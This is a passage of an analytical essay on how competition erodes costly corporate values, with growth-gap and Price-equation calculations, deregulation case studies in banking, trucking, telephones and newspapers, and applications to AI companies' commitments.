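The direct cost to Anthropic looks small. Losing the whole $200 million in one year would cut its revenue by 0.3% at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. The indirect cost could be much larger. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any estimate of the net cost should also subtract business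 from customers who trust Anthropic more because it kept its limits. No public figure exists for the indirect cost or for this added business.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the dispute didn't drive away most of its customers, though revenue might have grown faster without the designation. A company with Anthropic's growth and cash could absorb the loss, but a small supplier that sold mainly to the Pentagon and its contractors could not. Other AI companies may also drop their own limits to avoid the same treatment, an effect that wouldn't appear in Anthropic's accounts.

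## Estimating how fast competition removes a costly value

Selection makes a value rarer only when firms without it keep growing faster than firms with it. A seller can lose half its clients in a year without its values becoming rarer, if the clients go to sellers with the same values. When growth rates do differ, a short calculation converts the difference into the number of years it takes for the value to become rare.

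### From a growth gap to a number of years

Suppose the firms that keep a value have a combined revenue of K, and all the others have D. D grows faster than K by the growth gap, g. The ratio K/D then shrinks by a factor of e^(−g) each year, however fast the whole market grows. If p is the keepers' share of the market, K/D equals p/(1−p), the odds that a randomly chosen dollar of sales goes to a keeper. Taking logarithms gives a simple case of what biologists call the replicator equation:

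ln(p/(1−p)) after t years = ln(p/(1−p)) today − g × t

At a share of 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. At 5%, the odds are 1 to 19 and the logarithm is −2.94. A fall from 50% to 5% therefore takes 2.94/g years, or 147 years if the growth gap g is 2% a year. The formula uses continuous compounding. If Birch adds 9% and Ash 7% at the end of each year, the equivalent continuous gap is 1.85% and the fall takes 159 years, but this correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

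The keepers' share falls by about g × p × (1−p) a year, so it falls fastest when the market is evenly split. With a 2% gap, a share of 50% drops by half a percentage point a year, while a share of 99% takes more than 80 years to reach 95%. Someone who tracked only the share could conclude that competition was not removing the value. It is better to plot the logarithm of the odds, which falls by the same amount every year from the start.

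The formula can also be used to estimate the growth gap from a change in the keepers' share. If their share drops from 80% to 70% in four years, the logarithm of the odds falls from 1.39 to 0.85, which implies a growth gap of about 13% a year. That estimate is right only if no firm gave up the value in those four years.

### How a cost becomes a growth gap

When there are no market shares to compare, an estimator can predict the gap from the cost. Let m be the profit margin of a firm without the value, c the net cost of the value as a share of revenue, and k the capital a firm needs for each dollar of yearly revenue. A firm that reinvests all its profit grows by m/k a year if it lacks the value and by (m−c)/k if it keeps it. Subtracting one from the other gives

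g = c/k

The margin cancels out, but the capital requirement matters a great deal.

| Capital per $1 of yearly revenue | Growth gap if the value costs 2% | Years from 50% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1% | 294 |
| $1.00 (Ash and Birch) | 2% | 147 |
| $0.10 | 20% | 15 |

A steelworks might belong in the first row, and a business that rents its computers and gets paid quickly could be in the last. An automated economy that could expand its capital much faster might lower k even further.

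For a real company, k can be hard to determine. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, k is 2.1 if all the money it has raised counts as capital, and a 2% cost would take about 300 years to do the same damage. If only the part it has used up counts, k is 0.15 and the damage would take about 22 years. The formula also fits Anthropic poorly because most of its money has come from investors, who can widen the gap between firms by favouring the more profitable one or close it by supporting the one they admire.

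### Losing share and going under

The same cost can reduce a firm's market share long before it threatens the firm's survival. Suppose k is 1 and Birch's margin is 9%, as it is after the price cut.

| Net cost of the value | Keeper's margin and yearly growth | Years from 50% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 147 |
| 5% | 4% | 59 |
| 9% | 0% | 33 |
| 12% | −3% | 25 |

A keeper loses share at any cost above zero. Once the cost exceeds 9%, the margin it would have had without the value, the keeper needs savings or outside funds to survive, but its share doesn't drop suddenly at that point.

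Slack changes the survival threshold but not the share threshold. If Birch earned 30% and Ash 28%, Ash would be in no danger of closing, yet its share would shrink as fast as it does with margins of 9% and 7%. A value can therefore be disappearing from a market while every firm that holds it is profitable and growing. Cash reserves don't prevent this unless the firm spends them on growth. They can delay closure, though. At a cost of 12%, Ash would lose $3 million a year, and its $5 million of unabsorbed slack would keep it open for 20 months.

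### Owners who spend their profits

All these figures assume that owners reinvest all their profit. If both firms reinvest only half, their growth rates halve, so the gap between them does too, and the 147 years become 294. If the owners take out all the profit, neither firm grows and this kind of selection stops.

The owners of one firm may also reinvest more of their profit than the owners of the other. If Ash's owners reinvest everything, Ash keeps up with Birch as long as Birch's owners reinvest no more than 78% of their profit (7/9). With margins of 28% and 30%, Ash would keep up if Birch's owners took out just 7% of their profit. So a large margin can protect market share after all, but only if the owners of the firm that keeps the value reinvest a larger share of their profit than their rivals do.

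Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, proved a more general result. In their model, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow and decides each period how much to spend and how much to reinvest. The owner's discount factor is the weight they give to next period's spending compared with this period's. A firm's survival depends on this factor multiplied by the return on an extra dollar invested. If this number stays lower for one firm than for another by a steady margin, the first firm's share of the market's capital falls to zero.

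Birch turns a dollar into $1.09 in a year, and Ash turns it into $1.07. If Birch's owner has a discount factor of 0.95, Ash's owner needs one of 0.968 for Ash to keep up. With the preferences Blume and Easley use in their examples, Birch's owner then withdraws 5% of the firm's funds each year and Ash's owner withdraws 3.2%. A patient owner, such as a foundation that rarely needs the money, could sustain a 2% cost indefinitely.

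Dutta and Radner showed in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (1999) that large payouts can also bankrupt a firm. If Birch's owners take out too much money, Ash may outlive Birch even though Birch grows faster in an average year.

### When the more profitable firm does not win

The formula works only if the growth gap stays roughly constant, and price changes can prevent that. If Ash were the only firm selling checked returns and some clients insisted on them, the price of a checked return would rise as Ash shrank, until it covered the cost of checking. In Blume and Easley's model, a firm that is the sole producer of a good people want can't disappear, whatever rule it follows. The value then survives in a niche, and extrapolating from the early losses would wrongly predict that it disappears.

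Efficient firms can also fail when prices keep changing. In one simulation by Blume and Easley, consumers want two goods in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Two efficient firms each specialise in one of the goods, and two less efficient firms use other mixes. After a good year, a specialist reinvests its profit and produces so much that the price collapses and it takes a heavy loss. If the goods are complementary enough, these swings continue indefinitely, and the two inefficient firms end up with all the capital. Even a newcomer with an efficient method and a third of the market's capital eventually loses its share. Merging the two efficient firms would reverse the outcome, because one owner could balance the production of both goods.

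Investors were supposed to correct such failures. If they all have correct expectations and can trade claims on every possible outcome, they never fund the less profitable firm in the first place. Otherwise, investors who expect too much from a firm can keep it open, and may not go broke doing so. Blume and Easley later explained one way overoptimistic investors can survive. They bid up the price of an asset, which makes saving look like a poor deal to better-informed investors. Those investors spend more of their money now, and the optimists end up with a growing share of the wealth. Ash's backers could fund it for years, wrongly believing that its checks would soon attract many clients.

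### How strongly real markets select

Whether markets appear to favour the most efficient firms depends partly on how researchers measure efficiency. Suppose one bakery makes 120 loaves per worker a day and sells them at $2.00, while another makes 100 and sells them at $2.40. Both take in $240 per worker a day, so they look equally productive to a researcher who sees only revenue. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities. They found that producers with higher physical productivity tended to charge less. Studies based on revenue had therefore mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival, and underestimated both.

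Ash's checks lower its physical productivity, because each return takes more labour, but they may raise what clients will pay. Profit reflects both effects, so an estimate based only on returns per employee could overstate the competitive pressure to drop the checks.

The most useful figures on the link from profit to growth come from *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), by Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues. They studied manufacturers with at least 20 employees, using data from 1991 to 2004 for Italy and from 1989 to 2004 for France. For each industry they estimated how much faster a firm's sales grow when its gross operating margin is one percentage point higher. If g = c/k is right, this slope should be about 1/k. The table gives the median slope across industries and what it would imply for a value that costs 2% of revenue.

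| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, yearly data | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Implied years from 50% to 5% | 210 | 180 |
| Slope, averages over four or five years | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Implied years from 50% to 5% | 480 | 330 |

The yearly slopes would fit a k of 1.3 or 1.4, which is believable for manufacturers. The longer averages point to slower selection and may be more reliable, because a busy year can raise a firm's margin by spreading its fixed costs over more sales. Both sets of slopes are imperfect tests, because the method compares each firm with its own average, so a cost that a firm bears every year, as Ash does, would not show up in the slope. The French data also leave out firms that went through mergers or takeovers, so they miss one of the ways a firm like Ash could lose its rule.

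Bottazzi and colleagues call selection weak mainly because profit margins typically explain only about 5% of the variation in growth. Differences in profitability last for years, but a firm's growth in one year does little to predict its growth in the next. They suggest that many firms in the same industry hardly compete. Ferrari and Fiat both make cars, for example, but sell to different buyers. Firms also differ in how much they want to invest or expand, and imperfect markets let them act on those preferences.

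Selection can be steady across a large market even when the link is weak for individual firms, because luck averages out. Suppose chance typically moves a firm's yearly growth up or down by 20 percentage points. If one firm keeps the costly value and one rival drops it, a 2-point growth gap takes 200 years to have as large an effect as luck, but with 100 independent firms on each side it takes two years. Few companies sell leading AI models, so for decades we may learn almost nothing from their market shares about whether a small cost is holding some of them back.

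Results from other countries are similar. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found only a weak relationship between productivity and growth in manufacturing in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found that higher productivity improved newly founded American firms' chances of survival, but relative profitability made no significant difference. Current profit may be a poor guide for young firms, since many lose money on purpose while they grow. Selection was stronger in services and in less concentrated sectors, which describes Ash's market better than the market for leading AI models.

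The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect a 2% cost to eliminate a firm's values within a few years through slower growth alone. The data cover too short a period to rule out a slow decline over many decades. They also don't show that the values are safe, because firms can abandon them without losing any share.

### Separating selection from adaptation

The Price equation, which George Price derived for evolutionary biology, splits a change in how common something is into selection and adaptation. For a value that each firm either has (1) or lacks (0), it reads

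change in keepers' share = covariance(relative growth, value) + average(relative growth × change in the firm's own value)

Relative growth is a firm's final revenue over its initial revenue, divided by the same ratio for the whole market. Each firm counts in proportion to its initial revenue. The covariance measures selection, and it is negative if firms that keep the value grow more slowly than others. The second term measures adaptation, and it is zero if no firm adopts or drops the value.

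Suppose that, at the start of a year, the firms that make up half of a $100 million bookkeeping market check their filings. Over the year, that group grows by 7% and the other firms grow by 9%. One firm in the first group also stops checking.

| $ million | Start of year | End of year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that check throughout | 45 | 48.15 |
| Firm that cancels its checks | 5 | 5.35 |
| Firms that never check | 50 | 54.5 |
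| Share of the market with checks | 50% | 44.6% |

If the one firm had kept its checks, the share would have fallen to 49.5%. Selection therefore accounts for about 0.5 percentage points of the drop and adaptation for the other 5. Putting the total drop into the replicator formula would give a growth gap of 22% a year, more than ten times the true gap. To avoid this, the estimator has to record at both dates which firms hold the value, and follow each firm in between. New firms need a separate entry because they have no earlier value to compare with.

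Economists split productivity growth similarly, into improvements within firms and shifts of business between them. In the studies that Bottazzi and colleagues review, improvements within firms generally contribute more. In British data, shifts between firms lowered productivity. If costly values follow the same pattern, most of the loss will come from boards cancelling them.

### What exact copying changes

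Selection among firms is slow partly because firms don't copy themselves accurately. When Birch opens a new office, its new hires bring their own habits, and some of them may start checking filings. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) notes that a spin-off takes much of its character from its own leaders, and that chief executives can't be copied. If a company's descendants no longer resemble it after four generations, selection can't build on anything that happened more than four generations ago.

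DNA copying, by contrast, introduces about one error per hundred million letters per generation. Yudkowsky calculates that a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread through a population, and it can spread this way only because its copies stay accurate for that long. The replicator formula gives the same figure for a gene that spreads from one member of a population of 100,000 to all but one.

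AI models can be copied even more accurately, because every copy has the same weights and starts with the same habits. The copies also need little capital if their operator rents the computers. If the operator has to pay for only one month before money comes in, k is about 1/12, and a 2% cost creates a growth gap of 24% a year. The fall from 50% to 5% would then take 12 years instead of 147.

But exact copying can also stop selection. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) recommends it because a machine that produces only the same design can't evolve. If every bookkeeping agent were a copy of one careful model, there would be no careless agents to outcompete the careful ones. Selection among AI models therefore depends on how many variants are on sale and how freely customers can change a model through instructions or further training.

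Yudkowsky's argument concerns complex adaptations, which take many rounds of accurate copying to build up, but a value can be lost in a single step. A reader's comment under the essay gives the example of a self-replicating machine with a separate circuit that stops it from copying itself. One machine without a working circuit would be enough to start a runaway population, without evolving anything new. Similarly, one popular version of an agent without the checks could spread through a market where no such agent had existed before.

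How far carelessness spreads also depends on how long customers keep using the same model. Most of Anthropic's revenue, for example, comes from models at most six months old. Over six months, a growth gap of 24% a year would lower the careful agents' share only from 50% to 47%. The developer then trains a successor and decides again which habits it should have, perhaps after looking at which agents sold best. In the Price equation, replacing a careful model with a careless successor counts as adaptation. Selection by copying has more time to work on open-weight models, because people can keep running and modifying them long after the developer has replaced them.

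## What happened when slack shrank in banks, trucking, telephones and newspapers

Differences in growth between firms remove a costly practice slowly, but a whole industry can also lose much of its slack at once. Every firm then has to decide what to stop paying for. This happened in four American industries after the law changed or a new technology arrived, and economists have measured some of what the firms gave up.

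### Why competition makes discrimination expensive

In 1957 Gary Becker described employers' prejudice as a "taste for discrimination" that costs them profit. Suppose equally skilled men earn $50,000 and women $40,000, and a firm with revenue of $6 million needs 60 staff. Hiring only men costs $3 million, which is $600,000 more than hiring only women, or 10% of revenue. If firms need a dollar of capital per dollar of revenue, the growth-gap formula implies that all-male firms competing with all-female firms would fall from half the market to 5% in 29 years.

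Black (1999) explains in *Investigating the link between competition and discrimination* that a firm that prefers to hire men can bear the cost indefinitely if it faces little competition. She cites a 1997 study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, who found that among firms with market power, those that employed more women made higher profits. The firms that employed fewer women were apparently paying for their preference out of slack.

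Unprejudiced firms compete to hire women, which raises women's pay towards men's. Once pay is equal, an employer no longer loses money by hiring only men. Competition could therefore close the pay gap and still leave some prejudiced employers in business.

### Banks and the pay of women and Black workers

Until the 1970s, American states protected their banks by restricting where rivals could open branches. Only twelve let a bank open branches anywhere in the state. Over the next 25 years the states lifted these restrictions at different times, and banks had to lower their prices and become more efficient. Black and Strahan (2001), in *The Division of Spoils*, tested who had shared in the banks' extra profits.

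Deregulation lowered men's pay in banking by about 12% and women's by 3%. These estimates measure how bank workers' pay changed relative to other workers' pay in the same state, minus the same figure for states that had not deregulated. A simple comparison of pay before and after deregulation would have been misleading, because average pay in banking rose from about $30,000 in 1976 to about $40,000 in 1996 (in 1997 dollars) for other reasons. If a man had earned $40,000 and a woman $30,000, these reductions would leave them earning $35,200 and $29,100, and the gap between them would shrink from 25% to 17%.

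The pay gap between men and women narrowed mostly because men lost extra pay. Women also got better jobs, and their share of managerial posts rose by about 4 percentage points. Men may have received more of the profits because they bargained harder, in which case competition removed a bargaining advantage rather than a prejudice. But that doesn't easily explain why banks promoted more women once profits fell.

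Black also worked with Elizabeth Brainerd on manufacturing, where imports had increased competition. They compared industries in which the four largest firms made at least 40% of sales with industries that were already competitive and so should have had little room to discriminate. When imports' share of the market rose by 10 percentage points, the gap between men's and women's pay (after allowing for education, age and race) fell by 6.6% more in the concentrated industries. Growing imports in the concentrated industries explain about a quarter of the narrowing of the manufacturing pay gap between 1977 and 1994. The overall effect of trade on women's relative pay was still negative, perhaps because imports replaced low-skilled jobs that many women held.

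Bank deregulation also affected firms outside banking, because cheaper loans made it easier to start a business. In *Bank Deregulation and Racial Inequality in America*, Levine, Rubinstein and Levkov (2014) used this to test Becker's argument on the pay of Black men. If prejudice was holding down their pay, new firms should have raised it most where prejudice was strongest. To compare prejudice across states, they ranked states by how far the 1970 rate of marriage between Black and white people fell below the rate predicted from the population's racial make-up, age and education.

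| | States with more racial bias | States with less racial bias |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pay gap in 1976 | 21% | 15% |
| Narrowing five years after deregulation, data to 1994 | 7.6 points | 1.4 points (could be chance) |
| The same, data to 2006 | 6.3 points | 2.8 points (could be chance) |

Deregulation increased the number of new companies in both the more and the less biased states, but it clearly raised Black men's relative pay only in the more biased ones, where it removed about a third of the pay gap in five years. This contrast is weaker in the longer data. The pay gap before deregulation did not predict when a state would deregulate, so a change in racial attitudes is less likely to have caused both deregulation and the pay gains. The marriage-based measure of bias is crude, but errors in it should shrink the difference between the two groups rather than create one.

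This effect built up gradually because it depended on new firms. Five years after a state lifted either kind of restriction, people were founding companies at a rate about 10% higher, and the rate was still rising. Levine and colleagues estimate that the new firms raised Black men's relative pay by 4 or 5% in the more biased states. Competition among lenders may have continued to help since then. *Bank Competition and Entrepreneurial Gaps* (Li, 2026) finds that interstate banking deregulation between 1994 and 2021 narrowed racial and gender gaps in who starts a business.

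### Trucking and the union premium

Between 1935 and 1980, the Interstate Commerce Commission decided which trucking companies could carry freight between states, and it let them set rates together. Share prices give an idea of how much slack this created. *The Incidence of Regulatory Rents in the Motor Carrier Industry* (Rose, 1985) found that announcements of deregulation lowered the future profits investors expected by an amount equal to 8–19% of the companies' total value. Workers had a stake in the old system too. The Teamsters, the drivers' union, fought deregulation alongside the truckers' trade association, according to the economics site Econlib.

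The Commission began to let in more newcomers in the late 1970s, and the Motor Carrier Act of 1980 opened interstate trucking to competition. *Labor Rent Sharing and Regulation* (Rose, 1987) compared the pay of union and non-union drivers before and after the change. The union premium fell from 50% to less than 30%, which cost union drivers between $950 million and $1.6 billion a year. Non-union pay hardly changed, as one would expect if the union had been collecting a share of profits that regulation protected.

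The union also lost members. *Competition drives the trucking industry* (Engel, 1998) reports that 62% of drivers at for-hire trucking companies belonged to a union in 1973, 30% in 1984 and 23% in 1996. Non-union companies had lower labour costs and could win customers by charging less.

Trucking is a less clean test than banking because Congress deregulated the whole country at once, just as two recessions hit. Engel thinks both deregulation and the recessions caused the job losses of those years. The original premium may also have been smaller than 50%. *Trucking Deregulation and Labor Earnings* (Hirsch 1993) followed individual drivers over time and found far smaller premiums, so part of the difference seems to have come from the drivers themselves.

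*Compensation, unionization, and deregulation in the motor carrier industry* used company records and found that average pay barely fell at the union companies that survived, while many other union companies left the industry. Much of the decline in union pay that appears in surveys of drivers therefore came from selection among companies, not from pay cuts within them. Someone who studied only the survivors would have wrongly concluded that high pay did not threaten a company's survival.

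Selection worked faster in truckload freight than in less-than-truckload freight. A truckload company carries a full load from one customer to one destination, so anyone with a truck can enter the business. A less-than-truckload company collects small shipments and sorts them at a network of terminals, which takes much more capital. Burks and Guy (2012), in *What Are Over-the-Road Truckers Paid For*, found that union membership and the union premium both fell sharply in truckload freight, while in less-than-truckload freight the premium survived and membership fell slowly. They attribute this to the way the work is organised, which gave the union bargaining power that deregulation did not remove. The cost of building terminals probably also helped by keeping newcomers out.

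Some of the companies' savings were smaller than they looked. By the 1990s, large truckload companies were losing 80–100% of their drivers a year, compared with about 15% at the better-paying less-than-truckload companies. A few truckload companies had begun to raise wages to save on recruitment. Customers gained a great deal, as the country's freight bill fell from 7.6% of GDP in 1980 to 6% in 1996.

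Safety costs money, but trucking became safer as competition increased. Between 1975 and 1990, the fatality rate for large combination trucks fell by 59%, compared with 40% for all vehicles. Levine and colleagues also cite two studies that found that trucking deregulation raised the relative pay of Black workers. So the loss of slack reduced a premium that many people would defend, but it also reduced Black workers' pay disadvantage, which few would defend.

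### Bell Labs before and after the break-up

The Bell System, owned by AT&T, ran more than 85% of America's local telephone service and a similar share of long-distance calls. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), most of Bell's local telephone companies contributed a fixed share of their revenue to fund this work, and state regulators let them recover the money from customers. In 1982 they paid $464.5 million for fundamental research and systems engineering. Long-term research was expensive, but its net cost to AT&T's shareholders was probably close to zero, because telephone users paid for it and couldn't switch to another provider.

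On 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies to settle a government antitrust case. It kept most of Bell Labs but lost the local companies' contributions to its funding. It now faced competition from the long-distance companies MCI and Sprint, which had no such laboratory to support. The local companies set up their own joint laboratory, Bellcore.

Little seemed to change for some years. In *Bell system R&D activities*, Noll (1987) found no major change in staff or funding, but worried that the laboratory would become more secretive and its funding less stable. The National Research Council reports Noll's later figures, which cover all the successor companies.

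| | 1981 | 1997 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,200 | 1,920 | 1,570 |
| Spending on research and development | $3.2 billion | – | $6 billion |

If the spending figures are not adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly grew, since American consumer prices nearly doubled over those twenty years. The kind of research changed more than the amount. The National Research Council describes a shift from long-term questions to work with an early payoff. Hoke's *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* reports that the local companies became less willing to share a laboratory as they began to compete with one another, and they sold Bellcore. AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, as Lucent in 1996. Lucent spent about 1% of its revenue on research at Bell Labs, so the research budget shrank when revenue fell. In 2008, 24 years after the break-up, its successor, Alcatel-Lucent,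 stopped doing basic physics.

Around 2000, MIT Technology Review described a "remarkable resurgence" at Bell Labs and reported that scores of scientists there were still doing basic research. AT&T's break-up doesn't fully explain the later decline, because other big companies cut research without being broken up. General Electric's corporate laboratory had 1,649 staff with doctorates in 1979 and 475 in 1998, while the company's sales roughly quadrupled. Companies may have cut research partly because rivals use published science. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) studied 800,000 publications by American companies and found that firms do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when their rivals use it.

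The break-up of Bell did not necessarily hurt the public. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compared patents in the technologies Bell had worked on with patents in similar technologies it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields, or about 1,065 more. Bell's own patents fell by 24%, or about 107 a year, but its number of top inventions did not fall. Other companies could now sell equipment to Bell's former local companies, which gave them a reason to invent.

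Patents are a poor measure of radio astronomy or solid-state physics, so these results are compatible with a loss of basic science. But the results show that a practice can shrink at the firm known for it while something closely related grows in the rest of the industry. Anyone who counts only what that firm gave up will overstate the damage.

### Newspapers after Craigslist

American local newspapers used to have near-monopolies on classified advertising, because sellers wanted the paper with the most readers and buyers wanted the one with the most advertisements. In 2000, newspapers earned $19.6 billion from classifieds, about 40% of their advertising revenue. This income helped pay for reporting that attracted few advertisers itself, such as coverage of the town council.

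Craigslist, a website where most ads are free, opened in different areas at different times starting in 1995, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the internet in general. They can also compare newspapers that depended heavily on classified ads with those that did not.

Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, studied how a business that serves several groups of customers responds when it loses market power over one of them. They reported the final results in *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*. After Craigslist arrived, newspapers that relied more on classifieds cut their classified rates by about 21% relative to the others. They also raised subscription prices by about 3%, which shifted some of the cost from advertisers to readers, and lost about 4% of their circulation.

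Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, used Craigslist's spread across counties between 1995 and 2009 to study how online competition affected newsrooms. Newspapers more exposed to Craigslist cut newsroom and management staff, and were especially likely to cut editors who covered politics. They then printed less about politics and lost readers, particularly those with a strong interest in politics. In affected areas, more people voted along party lines, and candidates with more extreme views did better in congressional elections.

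Nationally, newspapers' classified revenue fell to about $6 billion in 2009, less than a third of its 2000 level. Newsroom jobs fell by about a quarter over roughly the same period, from about 56,000 to 41,500. These figures give a sense of the scale, but they also reflect the 2008 recession, job sites, and readers' move online.

The newspapers dropped political coverage because the money that had paid for it was gone. No rival had won their readers by covering politics more cheaply, since Craigslist does no reporting. A measure of competitive exposure based only on the market for news would therefore not have shown the danger. The same problem applies to any costly practice that a company funds from another line of business, including AI research that Google pays for with advertising.

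Political coverage also benefits many people who don't pay for it, as does a classifier that blocks help with weapons. Voters are better off when a newspaper's reporting deters the mayor from misconduct, whether or not they subscribe.

### When competition spreads good or bad conduct

Import competition can also lead companies to increase their social and environmental efforts. *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) examines large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some manufacturers to foreign rivals but not others. The exposed companies increased these efforts relative to the rest. Flammer's explanation is that they could not match foreign rivals on price and wanted another way to stand out.

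We would expect that if these efforts made or saved firms more money than they cost. The finding applies best to practices that customers and outside raters can see, such as charitable programmes or pollution controls. It would be much weaker evidence about a practice like Ash's checks if clients never learned of them.

The economist Andrei Shleifer described the opposite case in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). He considered child labour, corruption, excessive executive pay, earnings manipulation and the commercial activities of universities, and argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition encourages. Suppose two importers each owe $100,000 in customs duty, and one pays an official $20,000 to lose the paperwork, which saves $80,000 and lets that importer charge less. The honest importer now has to bribe someone too, accept a lower income or leave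 the trade, so bribery can spread without anyone becoming greedier.

Shleifer also thought that competition helps ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people are more willing to pay for decent conduct and for governments that enforce it. This is reassuring about child labour, which has become rare in rich countries. But the improvement can take generations, which is too slow to help the honest importer now.

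Car inspections provide a good test of the short-run argument. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars failed were more likely to go elsewhere next time. Drivers want lenient inspectors, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage drivers choose.

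Experimental evidence points the same way but is weak. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally. They ran 45 of the 95 designs online, with 18,123 participants. On average, competition worsened moral behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. At that effect size, a randomly chosen competing participant would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competing one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

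The results differed a lot across designs, so a single experiment is weak evidence. The experiments also left out most of what happened in trucking. A participant who behaved well might earn a little less, but nobody went bankrupt, lost investors or competed with the same rival for ten years. The experiments measure how much competition changes people's behaviour on the spot, which is a form of adaptation, but they cannot measure selection.

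### Britain's Factory Acts

Britain's Factory Acts are early examples of laws that protected a costly practice by binding every competitor. Early nineteenth-century cotton mills employed young children because their labour was cheap. If, for example, refusing to employ them raised a mill's costs by 3%, a mill that refused alone would lose money or customers. If every mill had to refuse, the price of cloth would rise by up to 3%, and no mill would gain an advantage over another.

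Some manufacturers understood this. The elder Sir Robert Peel, a wealthy cotton manufacturer, sponsored the laws of 1802 and 1819 that first limited children's work in mills. Twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, asked in 1863 for a law on child labour in their trade, explaining that no agreement among manufacturers could solve the problem. Parliament extended the Factory Acts to potteries the next year.

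Mill owners widely ignored the early Factory Acts, which left enforcement to local magistrates. The Factory Act of 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week and appointed four inspectors. Parents and employers could still lie about a child's age, since England did not register births until 1837. Each mill that got away with cheating put the mills that obeyed back at some disadvantage.

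The rule also cost some mills more than others. The economist Howard Marvel argued in 1977 that the 1833 Act favoured owners of steam-powered mills, because water-powered mills needed long days to make up for time lost when rivers ran low. A firm may therefore support a common rule because it expects the rule to hurt its rivals more. Clark Nardinelli, an economic historian, argued in 1980 that better machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour in textiles and that the Act only sped up the decline. If he is right, the decline was partly due to the growth that Shleifer later emphasised.

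Opponents of the Factory Acts warned that foreign mills, which were exempt, would take business from British ones. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior calculated that a mill earned its entire net profit in the last hour of the day, and concluded that a ten-hour limit would ruin the industry. He had subtracted the lost hour's sales but not the cost of the cotton the mill would no longer use. Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours a day in 1847, and Britain's cotton industry kept growing.

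### How long the change takes and what moves first

Competition affected pay much faster than it affected research. In trucking, union membership fell from about 60% of drivers in the 1970s to about 25% in 1990. If most of that drop happened after 1980, the odds that a driver belonged to a union fell at the rate a growth gap of 15% a year would produce. But at the Bell companies, the number of researchers was still rising more than a decade after the break-up.

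A trucking company that pays high wages loses a customer as soon as a cheaper company offers to carry the load. A telephone company that stops basic research saves money at once and may not miss the results for twenty years, but it has no urgent need to stop while it remains profitable. Its managers may keep the laboratory out of pride or habit until a bad year. A practice that has survived the first few years of competition may therefore still end in a recession or under a new chief executive.

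Several measurements changed before companies' practices did. Trucking companies' share prices fell when the government announced deregulation. In telephones, buying habits changed first. Watzinger and Schnitzer report that Bell's local companies bought 92% of their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer in 1982 and 58% by 1986. Noll found research staff and budgets still intact during those years. Among banks' borrowers, the number of new companies rose before most of the change in pay.

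Bell Labs kept its scientists in 1984 but lost an income that did not depend on any manager's annual decision. Its research then had to compete for money with projects that would pay off sooner. A change from a fixed share of revenue to a yearly budget is easy to overlook because it has no immediate visible effect. An estimator following an AI company's safety research should look for such a change, as well as for growing secrecy and shorter projects, either of which can alter the research before anyone loses a job.

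### The danger of choosing cases that fit

These four industries are not a random sample. Economists study deregulation where they expect it to have changed something, and studies that find large effects are easier to publish. Practices that survived a loss of slack attract much less research. Bell Labs is famous because it was extraordinary, and any extraordinary laboratory will probably look more ordinary twenty years later, whatever happens to its owner.

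Airline maintenance is one such practice. When the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that airlines would cut spending on maintenance. Fatal accidents kept getting rarer, so a prediction based only on the loss of slack would have been wrong. Airlines still had to obey federal safety rules, and a crash is so bad for business that much of the spending on safety probably pays for itself.

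A fairer test would list every costly practice in an industry before its slack shrank, estimate the net cost of each, and track them all, including those nobody expected to change. Nobody seems to have done this for any of the four industries. Trucking comes closest, because researchers have studied several practices there for different reasons. The extra pay of union drivers and the disadvantage of Black drivers both shrank, while the roads became safer.

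## Which costly commitments AI companies have kept or dropped

A full list of costly practices is easier to compile for AI companies than for trucking companies or newspapers, because AI companies publish many of their commitments with dates and version numbers. If a company drops a commitment because of competition, that is more direct evidence of competitive pressure than a low profit margin.

### How to code a change

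An estimator can record five facts about each commitment. The last column supposes that Ash cancels its accountants' checks.

| Fact to record | What it helps to judge | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| What the company promised | Whether anyone could tell if it broke the promise | An accountant checks every filing |
| What keeping it cost | Whether there was much to gain by dropping it | 2% of revenue |
| When it changed | How much slack the company had at the time | A month after the price cut |
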